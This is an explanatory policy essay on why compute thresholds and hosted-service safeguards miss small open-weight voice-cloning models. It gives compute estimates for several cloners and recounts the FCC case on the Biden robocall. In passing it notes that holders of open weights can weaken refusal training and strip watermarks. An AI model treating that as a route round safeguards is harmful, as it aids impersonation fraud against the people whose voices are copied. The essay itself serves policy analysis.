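# Small specialized generative models and the limits of compute-threshold governance

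## What compute thresholds and API safeguards are meant to cover

Small specialized generative models produce one narrow kind of synthetic media, such as speech in a particular person's voice, video with one face swapped for another, or pictures of a single individual. A developer can build one from scratch on modest hardware or adapt a larger model that someone else has published. Many run on a laptop, and some run on a phone. People use them for dubbing, games and assistive speech, but also for fraud, impersonation and sexual images of people who did not consent.

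Governments and companies have relied heavily on compute thresholds and API-level safeguards to control more powerful AI, but both work poorly for small specialized generative models. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law imposes duties on the developer. A voice cloner that took little computation to train falls far below it. An API-level safeguard is a check that a company applies when it runs a model on its own servers and gives users access through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Once the voice cloner's files are on a user's own computer, the user can run it without going through a company that could apply such checks.

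### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centers, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need about ten years to reach 10^23 FLOP, a thousand years to reach 10^25 and ten thousand to reach 10^26.

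Developers of language models usually estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds another four.

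*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same formula to much smaller models. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the Llama figure.

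The formula suits dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, a developer can multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission does this for an image generator with one billion parameters, which took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100s. At half the chips' peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, the training used about 10^23 FLOP.

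A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. One language model in the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a model six times its size. "Small" in "small specialized model" therefore refers to training compute. The term means a generative model built or adapted for one narrow task with far less compute than any legal threshold.

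There is some dispute over what to count. The Commission wants developers to decide whether a model crosses the highest European threshold by adding up all the compute that contributed to its abilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and the generation of private synthetic data. The total excludes compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A small model can therefore acquire some of a large model's skill without the large model's FLOPs being added to its count.

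Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They point out that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total, and that the largest ordinary case they know of added about 14%. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning may therefore give an adapted model the ability that causes harm while adding little to the compute total, even when it is counted.

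### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold for advanced general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue that a model above the threshold lacks the capabilities of the leading systems, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match theirs.

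The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold for deciding which models count as general-purpose. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. The draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission raised it after deciding that its smallest example models, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

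This lower test is only an indication, and what decides whether a model falls in the category is the range of things it can do. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to turn text into speech. It has ten times the necessary compute and the right kind of output, but the Commission still places it outside the category if generating speech is all it can do competently. A dedicated voice cloner trained with that much compute could therefore remain out of scope. The same reasoning excludes models that only write songs, enlarge images or fill in missing parts of pictures.

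Being in scope would not change much either. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires providers to get consent from people whose voice or face the model imitates. If the provider releases the model under a free and open-source license, most of the documentation duties do not apply.

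The Commission considers someone who adapts another developer's model to be the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, that means more than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or over three years of nonstop computation on a single A100. Hobbyists who want a model to draw one particular person use far less compute than this. They generally use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present, and presents this as a benefit because it lets most developers build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

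*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A regulation amending the AI Act came into force on July 27. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed duties for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force, so the 10^25 presumption still applies. The regulation also added two prohibitions that apply from December 2, 2026, one of them against nudification, the use of AI to make a clothed photograph of a person appear nude or sexual.

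The 10^25 threshold is under pressure to rise. About 30 public models had crossed it by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the load on local firms. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast. This threshold would rise as the largest training runs grew, leaving small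 models further below it each year.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first US compute threshold in October 2023. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump later revoked the order. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

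States have since passed their own laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute threshold and, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the same revenue threshold. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, a similar law that will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The revenue threshold makes these laws even less applicable to small models, since a person who publishes a voice cloner from home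 has neither the compute nor the income to fall under the main duties.

### The dispute over thresholds

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. Their case begins with scaling laws, the observed tendency of a model's errors to fall predictably as training compute rises. Fewer errors tend to bring more ability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if many people depend on it and it fails. A developer can also calculate compute easily and estimate it before training starts, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities requires a model to test. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. And because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold spares universities, startups and individuals.

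Heim and Koessler consider compute an imperfect proxy for risk that should serve only as a first filter. The threshold identifies general-purpose models for scrutiny, and evaluations of those models then help determine what the developer has to do. They think most requirements in a full system of AI law would not depend on compute. They accept that "certain low-compute models could present significant risks", and they expect rules outside the general-purpose regime to deal with part of that problem.

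The computer scientist Sara Hooker was much more critical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail at reducing risk. She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She added that no model in use at the time met the criteria of the US executive order. The order addressed dangers that future models might pose rather than the harms existing models were already causing.

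The last detail was soon out of date, as Kumar and Manning counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. The complaint about priorities holds up better, because having more models above the threshold does not reduce harm from models below it. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant challenges but had misjudged the purpose of thresholds and described the existing rules inaccurately. Their reply has force because, if a threshold only selects models for testing, a loose fit between compute and risk leads to some wasted tests and some missed models, and a regulator can tolerate both. How many missed models are tolerable depends on which other rules apply to them.

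In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected to compute thresholds because of the incentives they create. American banking law places extra duties on banks above a certain size, which works tolerably well because banks want to grow anyway. But compute is a cost that firms already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to get the same ability from fewer operations.

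Ball saw problems with both raising the threshold and leaving it fixed. If governments keep raising it to follow the frontier, they regulate only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities below the threshold. If governments leave it fixed, falling costs eventually bring much of the industry under supervision.

Heim and Koessler argue that, with a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold also gets a less capable model, and that better methods arrive gradually. But these improvements add up. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for five years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^23. A fixed threshold set to cover today's most capable systems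 would then miss new systems with the same capabilities. This is a better reason to review the threshold regularly than to abandon it.

Another defense of thresholds, the essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* in the AI newsletter Transformer, responds to critics on cost. It argues that a regulator without some threshold would have to demand expensive safety tests for every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. To partly address models becoming more efficient, it suggests that a law can also cover models that cost a certain amount to train or that match the abilities of those above the threshold. The essay concedes that thresholds are "poorly suited" to problems such as the spread of non-consensual sexual imagery, and that these need other approaches.

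Much of this exchange concerns large models and what happens as their abilities become cheaper. Ball's incentive explains why a general-purpose model might fall below a compute threshold. It doesn't apply to a face swapper, whose makers had no threshold to avoid because its task never needed much compute.

*Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a closer parallel, a fairly simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It used attributes such as dual nationality and income, and wrongly flagged families for debt collection. Some families were separated, and there were suicides. The case shows that a system needing little compute can ruin lives. The comparison with voice cloners and face swappers is imperfect, though, because a public agency ran the algorithm, and a court or parliament could hold that agency to account. When an anonymous person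 runs a model at home, there may be no institution to hold to account.

### What a hosted service can check

A compute threshold places duties on a model's developer, while control over each use has mostly come from whoever runs the model. In a hosted service, the operator keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers, and users see only their inputs and the model's outputs.

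API-level safeguards depend on requests passing through a machine that the operator controls. When a customer wants to copy a voice, for example, the operator can ask for proof that the speaker agrees, compare the recording with the voices of well-known politicians, and refuse a script that asks for bank details. It can also add a hidden mark to the finished audio and keep a log that ties the clip to an account. Later, it can close a fraudster's account, or switch off the whole product if releasing it was a mistake. These safeguards also require an operator who either wants the checks or is legally required to make them.

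Anyone can download open weights, a model's published parameters, and run them without the developer's involvement, so requests never reach a machine the developer controls. A developer may publish a filter or a watermarking program alongside the weights, but the user chooses whether to run it. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code, and "system" for everything around them, including the API. The safeguards in the voice example belong to the system, and an open release need only include the model. The developer has no log of what users make and no accounts to close, and deleting the original download page does not delete the copies people already have.

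Some safeguards can remain in place after a developer releases a model's weights. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, although anyone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals with further training. A license can also forbid harmful uses. The Commission's guidelines let a developer include proportionate safety terms in an open-source license, and verify users before they download the model, without losing the AI Act's exemptions for open-source releases. But those exemptions also require the license to let recipients redistribute the model. Someone who passes the identity check can therefore lawfully give a copy to people who would have failed it, and the license terms then restrain only those who choose to follow them.

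Ball noticed the same difficulty in connection with Apple's efforts to run AI assistants directly on its devices. Many proposed laws would in effect have required developers to monitor their users and be able to shut a model down. Ball thought this would probably be impossible, or at least much harder, for a model that runs locally.

Openness and training compute are separate properties. Some very large models have open weights, but a compute threshold may still apply to their developers. A company can keep a small voice model on its own servers, where it sees each request and can apply every check described above. Neither approach covers a model that takes little compute to train and has open weights, because its training falls below the threshold and people can run their own copies without sending requests to an operator.

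### Three claims about the gap

The complaint that compute thresholds do nothing about voice clones or fake nudes can mean that thresholds miss small specialized models, that the people who designed thresholds never meant to cover such models, or that no other law covers them either. These three claims need different evidence, but writers on both sides tend to conflate them.

These models fall far below every legal compute threshold. In Europe, most of them would be excluded even if they used more compute, because their capabilities are too narrow. Changing the threshold in the Commission's guidelines would therefore not be enough to cover a model that can only produce speech.

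There is also good evidence that thresholds had another purpose. Heim and Koessler wrote about general-purpose models and risks of large-scale harm to society. In its defense of thresholds, Transformer lists sexual imagery as a problem for other tools, and the Commission includes narrow models in its examples of what the rules don't cover. A fraud committed with a cloned voice therefore doesn't show that the 10^25 threshold has failed at its intended purpose. Still, anyone who defends thresholds by saying that small models should be left to other laws should be able to say which laws, and whether they work.

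It is much less certain whether any other law covers these models. Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to address only part of the risk from low-compute models. Laws against fraud or abusive images may apply to the person who uses a tool, and newer rules may apply to those who sell, advertise or host it, even if nobody can find the developer. The nine cases that follow test this claim. They differ in who made, distributed and used the tool, and therefore in whether a law or a company could still stop anyone involved.

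## A voice cloner that runs on a phone, and how low a threshold would have to go

In November 2026 the San Francisco company Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini, a model that reads text aloud in the voice of the speaker in a sample recording. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and an M3 MacBook Air. Speech starts within 0.8 seconds of a request on the phone and within 0.45 seconds on the laptop. The compressed model takes up 0.66 to 1.03 gigabytes, and another version runs in a web browser.

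Zyphra published the model's weights and the code for running and training it, so anyone can clone a voice without sending Zyphra a recording, a script or an account name.

### How zero-shot voice cloning works

One way to copy a voice is to fine-tune a speech model on recordings of it. In zero-shot voice cloning, the user supplies a short recording and the model imitates the voice without further training. ZONOS3-Mini does this with an audio codec, a speaker embedding, a backbone that predicts audio codes, and a decoder.

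The codec makes sound compact enough to predict. A recording at the quality Zyphra uses holds 44,100 measurements per second, far too many for a model to generate one by one at a useful speed. Zyphra's codec, ZAC-1, reduces each second to 15 frames and describes each frame with ten codes, each chosen from a fixed list of 4,096 entries. One code mainly captures what the speaker is saying. The other nine describe how it sounds, each adding part of the detail that the earlier codes leave out. Each code takes 12 bits, so a second of speech takes 15 × 10 × 12 = 1,800 bits, compared with about 700,000 for an uncompressed 16-bit recording.

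A separate network turns the sample recording into a speaker embedding, a list of 192 numbers that summarizes the voice. Zyphra trained this network to tell speakers apart, so two recordings of one person should produce similar lists even if the words differ. The user can instead feed in the codec's codes for the sample. Those codes carry the speaker's rhythm and the sound of the room as well as the voice, but in Zyphra's tests the embedding gave a closer match.

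The backbone takes the voice sample and the text and predicts the codes for each frame of audio in turn, much as a language model predicts one word after another. To train it, Zyphra paired clips of the same speaker from different parts of one recording. The backbone received the first clip as a reference, along with the text of the second, and learned to predict the second clip's codes. The training data held 6.1 million hours of speech, enough for the model to learn to reproduce voices in general, including those of people not in the data. Later fine-tuning taught it to work from the embedding too.

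The backbone has 886 million parameters but uses only about 100 million of them for each position in the sequence. A position holds either a piece of text or one frame of audio, and a routing step selects a few small subnetworks, called experts, to process it. This mixture-of-experts design makes the model faster on a phone and reduces the compute needed to train it.

Finally, the decoder converts the predicted codes back into a sound wave. Zyphra supplies a pruned decoder with 144 million parameters for phones and laptops. The developers compared the model's clones with those of ElevenLabs v4, a commercial voice model that is not available for download. Across four languages, the two sets of clones scored about the same on an automated measure of similarity to the original speakers.

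### Estimating ZONOS3-Mini's training compute

The formula C ≈ 6ND gives a first estimate. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of parameters that work on each position, here 100 million. Clark and colleagues put D, the number of positions the backbone processed in its main training run, at 4.5 trillion:

6 × (1.0 × 10^8) × (4.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

The figure of 4.5 trillion fits the other details in the report. At 15 frames a second, 6.1 million hours of speech is about 330 billion frames. Zyphra went through the data ten times, which makes 3.3 trillion frames, and the text and reference clips plausibly account for the rest.

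The estimated 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP is about 37 times below the European Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, 3,700 times below the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, and 37,000 times below the 10^26 used in California and New York. It is also below the 10^22 figure in the Commission's draft guidelines.

The estimate omits several parts of the computation, most of them small. Zyphra fine-tuned the backbone for another 80,000 steps after the main run of 375,000, which adds about a fifth and brings the total to 3.3 × 10^21. Two final training rounds, aimed at reducing failures and pronunciation errors, used only 5,089 utterances. The formula also ignores attention, in which the model compares each position with earlier ones. Only two of the backbone's eleven layers compare a position with everything before it. For a ten-minute clip, the longest Zyphra used, attention adds roughly a tenth.

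The largest uncertainty is how much compute it took to train the codec, ZAC-1. It has 1.99 billion parameters, twenty times as many as the backbone uses on each position. Zyphra trained it for 600,000 steps on ten-second clips, but the report does not give the number of clips per step. Parts of the codec work at 15 positions a second and others at up to 240. If every parameter worked at the slowest rate, about 2,500 clips per step would bring the codec's training compute level with that of the backbone's main run. At the fastest rate, about 160 would be enough. The codec may therefore have taken as much compute as the backbone, or several times more. But even at the fastest rate, the total would pass 10^23 only if Zyphra had used more than 5,000 clips in every step.

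Counting all 886 million parameters, as if all were always active, would not change the result either. It gives 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the main run, a quarter of the Commission's indicator. Zyphra also needed less compute because the codec learned partly from the outputs of w2v-BERT 2.0, a speech model that other researchers had already trained and published.

### Cheaper cloners

ZONOS3-Mini covers dozens of languages and was trained on an unusually large collection of speech. A more limited cloner can take much less compute to train. *ZipVoice* (Zhu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 123-million-parameter model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi that clones voices in English and Chinese. The model matched the leading systems of its time in speech quality, and Xiaomi released both the code and the trained model.

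Xiaomi trained ZipVoice for a million updates of 4,000 seconds of audio each, or four billion seconds in all. Models of this type commonly divide sound into about 94 frames a second. At that rate, ZipVoice processed about 3.8 × 10^11 frames, and 6ND gives about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, a tenth of the ZONOS3-Mini figure. This estimate is probably too high for the main run, because many of the model's layers work on a shortened version of the sequence.

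Adapting an existing voice cloner takes even less compute. In *BanglaBox*, Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) adapted Chatterbox, an open voice cloner that Resemble AI had trained mainly for English, to the Bangla spoken in Bangladesh. They retrained only the 520-million-parameter part that predicts speech codes and left the voice encoder and the decoder unchanged. The resulting model clones a Bangla speaker's voice from three to ten seconds of audio. In a listening test with 24 native speakers, it scored higher for naturalness than Google's and Microsoft's Bangla voices.

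The training run took about 28 hours on one Nvidia H100, which can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic the researchers used. At 40% of that speed, a generous assumption for such a small job, the run used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 422 hours of training speech, at 25 codes a second and 50 passes, make 1.9 billion positions, for which 6ND gives a lower estimate of about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. The estimates probably differ because the chip spent much of its time waiting for data or repeating calculations to save memory.

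Both figures are far below the 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP that the Commission allows for adapting a 10^23 model before a provider's duties begin. The higher BanglaBox estimate is about 1/800 of that allowance. As precautions, Ahmed and colleagues got written consent from the actors they recorded and kept Chatterbox's inaudible watermark, though anyone who runs the code can remove the watermark.

Some open voice cloners take more compute to train. In *Raon-OpenTTS*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 510,000 hours of English speech from public sources. The smaller took about 1,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia B200s and the larger about 9,000. A B200 is rated at around 2,250 trillion operations per second, so if the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the larger model took about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It had the best speaker similarity of the open models in its developers' main comparison.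 Kim and colleagues published the weights, training code and data, so other developers don't have to collect and clean the speech themselves.

| Training run | Basis of estimate | FLOP | Times below 10^23 | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raon-OpenTTS, 1 billion parameters | 9,000 B200-hours at 40% | 2.9 × 10^22 | 3 | 340 |
| Raon-OpenTTS, 0.3 billion parameters | 1,000 B200-hours at 40% | 3.2 × 10^21 | 31 | 3,100 |
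| ZONOS3-Mini, main run of the backbone | 6ND | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 | 3,700 |
| ZipVoice | 6ND | 2.8 × 10^20 | 360 | 36,000 |
| BanglaBox, adapting Chatterbox | 28 H100-hours at 40% | 4 × 10^19 | 2,500 | 250,000 |

Each of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the one for BanglaBox by more, but the spread between them is much larger. All five runs produced working voice cloners, and the largest used about 700 times as much compute as the smallest. A threshold of 10^22 would cover only the larger Raon model, and one of 10^21 would add the smaller Raon model and ZONOS3-Mini. To include the BanglaBox run, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to about 10^19, and even that would miss it if the lower estimate is right.

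### Ordinary work at the same scale

A lower threshold would also cover a great deal of harmless computing. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the research organization RAND, argues that compute-based rules leave serious gaps for small models, and that simply adjusting the thresholds would disrupt legitimate research and business.

To find out how much compute an attacker needs, Puri reconstructed four kinds of campaign: an email fraud against the networking company Ubiquiti in 2015, the nudification app DeepNude from 2019, phone scams with cloned voices, and a network of automated accounts that posted on Twitter about the Brexit referendum. Puri broke each down into the text, images and audio a model would have to produce. For the Brexit network, this meant 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, over 15 to 30 days.

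The voice scam was a live call. One model transcribes two to ten seconds of the victim's speech, a language model writes a short reply, and a speech model reads it out, all within a second or two. Puri measured the operations and memory traffic for each kind of task on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center chip, and ran random trials across the plausible ranges. Puri then widened the results tenfold in both directions to allow for steps the simulation had missed and for more efficient software.

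Most of the estimates fell within what one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra can do. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri found that ten would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

The simulation used a general text-to-speech model from Meta in place of a voice cloner, and Puri did not count the fine-tuning needed to copy the voice of a victim's relative. ZONOS3-Mini makes both points less important because it needs no fine-tuning and already runs in real time on a phone. The phone result covers only speech generation. A fully automated call would also need the transcriber and the language model to run fast enough.

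Puri then profiled five ordinary workloads and reported that each needs more compute than any of the campaigns. Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call center took 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP, and screening a day's email for a company of 1,000 people took 10^14 to 10^15. Four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car took 10^16 to 10^17, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10^17 to 10^18. The largest workload, training a system that recommends advertisements, took 10^18 to 10^19.

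The paper's inputs do not support such a sweeping claim. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. In the smallest version of the Brexit botnet campaign, a model with two billion parameters writes 2.5 million tokens, which takes 10^16 FLOP. That is more than Puri's figures for the call center and the email filter. The email figure also contains an error, because the paper uses 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would produce 10 million. Correcting this raises the email filter's total to about 10^16 FLOP, the same as the smallest botnet. The largest simulated botnet needs 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is within the range for protein research.

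The evidence therefore shows that harmful and harmless workloads overlap in how much compute they use, which is all Puri's argument requires. A compute limit low enough to stop the propaganda campaign would also stop a day of protein research.

But nearly all of these figures measure the compute needed to run a model, while the thresholds in the AI Act and the American state laws count the operations used to train one. Puri's results are more relevant to export controls, which are meant to keep powerful chips away from certain buyers. A voice cloner could need little compute to run and still have taken 10^26 FLOP to train, or need a lot to run and have taken far less to train.

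The advertising system is the exception, because Puri measured a training run for it. That run used 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, almost the same as the lower estimate for the BanglaBox fine-tune. The system is a standard research benchmark with no obvious connection to fraud or impersonation, but a training threshold low enough to cover the voice cloner with the least training compute in the table would come close to covering the advertising system too.

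Puri's definition of a low-compute model is another reason for caution, because it covers any model with fewer than 30 billion parameters, however long it was trained. Training a model just under that size on 36 trillion tokens, as many as one of the Commission's small examples used, would take about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 65 times the Commission's indicator and about two-thirds of the systemic-risk threshold. European rules for general-purpose models would therefore already cover some of the models Puri calls low-compute.

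The paper has weaker evidence that such attacks are common than that they are cheap. Puri relies on the security companies McAfee and SlashNext, which both sell protection against online fraud. McAfee found that a quarter of the American adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. In describing the case study, Puri turns this into a scam "affecting" about 25% of Americans, although dozens of people may know the same victim. Puri also admits that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out all the campaigns. There is some direct evidence for voices. In one experiment Puri cites, people recognized synthetic speech only about 60% of the time, and the recordings came from lightweight models, one with fewer than 10 million parameters.

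### What a threshold of 10^21 would cover

The research group Epoch AI keeps the best-known public record of training compute. Its *AI models* list covers more than 3,500 machine-learning models going back to 1950. A separate list, *Large-Scale AI Models*, covers those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI describes as roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. That list had more than 180 models when Epoch AI announced its data hub.

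Epoch does not publish a ready-made count of models above 10^21, but counts at higher thresholds allow a rough guess. About 30 models had passed 10^25 by April 2025. The count at 10^23 was about six times as high, although the two counts may not date from the same month. If lowering the threshold by another factor of 100 multiplies the count by six again, a threshold of 10^21 would cover around 1,100 models in the database. The actual number must be between 180 and 3,500, so an estimate of about 1,000 is unlikely to be off by more than a factor of five or so.

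The number outside the database is certainly higher. Epoch focuses on models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, or cost a lot, and includes smaller ones much less consistently. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a single public leaderboard. A language model with one billion parameters reaches 10^21 FLOP after about 170 billion training tokens, which is very little by current standards, so almost any new language model of that size would exceed the threshold.

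Epoch does not record which models are dangerous, so the share of harmless ones is a matter of judgment. Suppose that one in ten of the thousand could convincingly imitate a real person's voice or face. This probably overstates the threshold's accuracy, since the database covers translation, game playing, biology and much else. The law would place duties on about 900 models that can't do this in order to reach the 100 that can, and it would still miss ZipVoice and BanglaBox.

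Lowering the threshold further would soon bring in individual researchers. One H100 at 40% of its rated speed reaches 10^21 FLOP in about a month and 10^19 in seven hours. With a threshold of 10^19 FLOP, a student who ran an experiment overnight would have to check whether they had legal duties.

There is a reasonable case for a lower threshold with lighter duties. Zyphra, Xiaomi and Krafton, the game company behind Raon-OpenTTS, work openly and publish technical reports with their employees' names on them. A law could require them to take steps before release, such as registering the model or assessing how people might misuse it. For a company that uses thousands of chip-hours on a model, filling in a form would be a small burden. Lawmakers could also limit the lower threshold to models that generate speech, much as President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold for models trained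 on biological sequences.

That would exempt most of the thousand models. But then the rule would distinguish voice cloners from everything else almost entirely by the description of the model, rather than its compute. The compute threshold would only exempt the voice cloners trained with the least compute, and there is little reason to think those are safer. The two parts of a speech rule also conflict, because a threshold high enough to exempt a university project would also exempt BanglaBox, a competent voice cloner built at university scale.

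### A falling target

Gains in efficiency would erode a lower threshold just as they erode the existing ones. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training a program to sort photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Two trends caused the fall. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Cheaper chips allow many more people to afford to train a given model, but training it still takes the same number of operations, so the model stays on the same side of a threshold. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, which for image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

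Speech models have recently improved faster than this, at least at one company. ZONOS2, which Zyphra released earlier in 2026, uses nine times as many parameters on each position as ZONOS3-Mini and divides speech into 5.7 times as many frames, so the newer backbone needs about one-fiftieth as many operations per second of training audio. ZONOS3-Mini makes slightly more errors in the words, 6.7% against 6.2%, but imitates voices more closely. Some of the reduction probably comes from moving work into the codec, so the whole system's operations have likely fallen by less than a factor of fifty.

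Heim and Pilz still favor overseeing the largest developers even as costs fall. In their account, greater efficiency has an access effect, which lets more people use an existing ability, and a performance effect, which lets the biggest spenders do something new with the same budget. The most dangerous abilities therefore usually appear first in the largest models. Governments then have a limited time to prepare before others catch up, and watching a few large companies closely helps them prepare. The argument is persuasive for abilities that only the largest models have. For voice cloning, that time has passed, and Heim and Pilz accept in a footnote that some dangerous specialized models may never have needed much compute.

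They also point out that big developers lose their advantage when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. Voice cloning may be near that point for many uses. A clone only has to convince a relative or a bank clerk over the phone, and a developer who can already do that has little reason to use more compute.

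If voice cloning follows the nine-month trend, a threshold set at 10^21 in December 2026 would have to drop to 10^20 by mid-2029 to cover an equivalent model. ZipVoice was already within a factor of three of 10^20 in 2025.

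## Voice-clone fraud and the checks made by hosted voice services

The operator of a hosted voice service can still control what its users do, unlike the developer of a voice cloner that runs on a phone. A scheme to mislead New Hampshire voters in January 2024 shows how much an operator's control can achieve.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in a copy of President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election," falsely implying that they could not vote in both. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer, gives a detailed account based on emails, payment records and an interview with him.

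At 8:57 on a Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans. The magician made the recording on the website of ElevenLabs, a company that sells hosted voice cloning, and sent back two versions at 10:13. In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, Starks (2024) pointed out that Kramer needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. The next evening, a calling company played the recording in 9,581 calls. On Kramer's instructions, the calls displayed the cell phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with them.

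An industry group that traces illegal calls found that Lingo Telecom had put some of the calls onto the telephone network. Lingo named its customer, and by February 7, 17 days after the calls, investigators had traced them to Kramer. He had assured the magician that nobody could trace them. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, analyzed the recording and concluded that it was made with ElevenLabs' software, which the magician confirmed to NBC News on February 23. For the link to ElevenLabs, the FCC cited Pindrop's analysis and the NBC interview, but no records from ElevenLabs.

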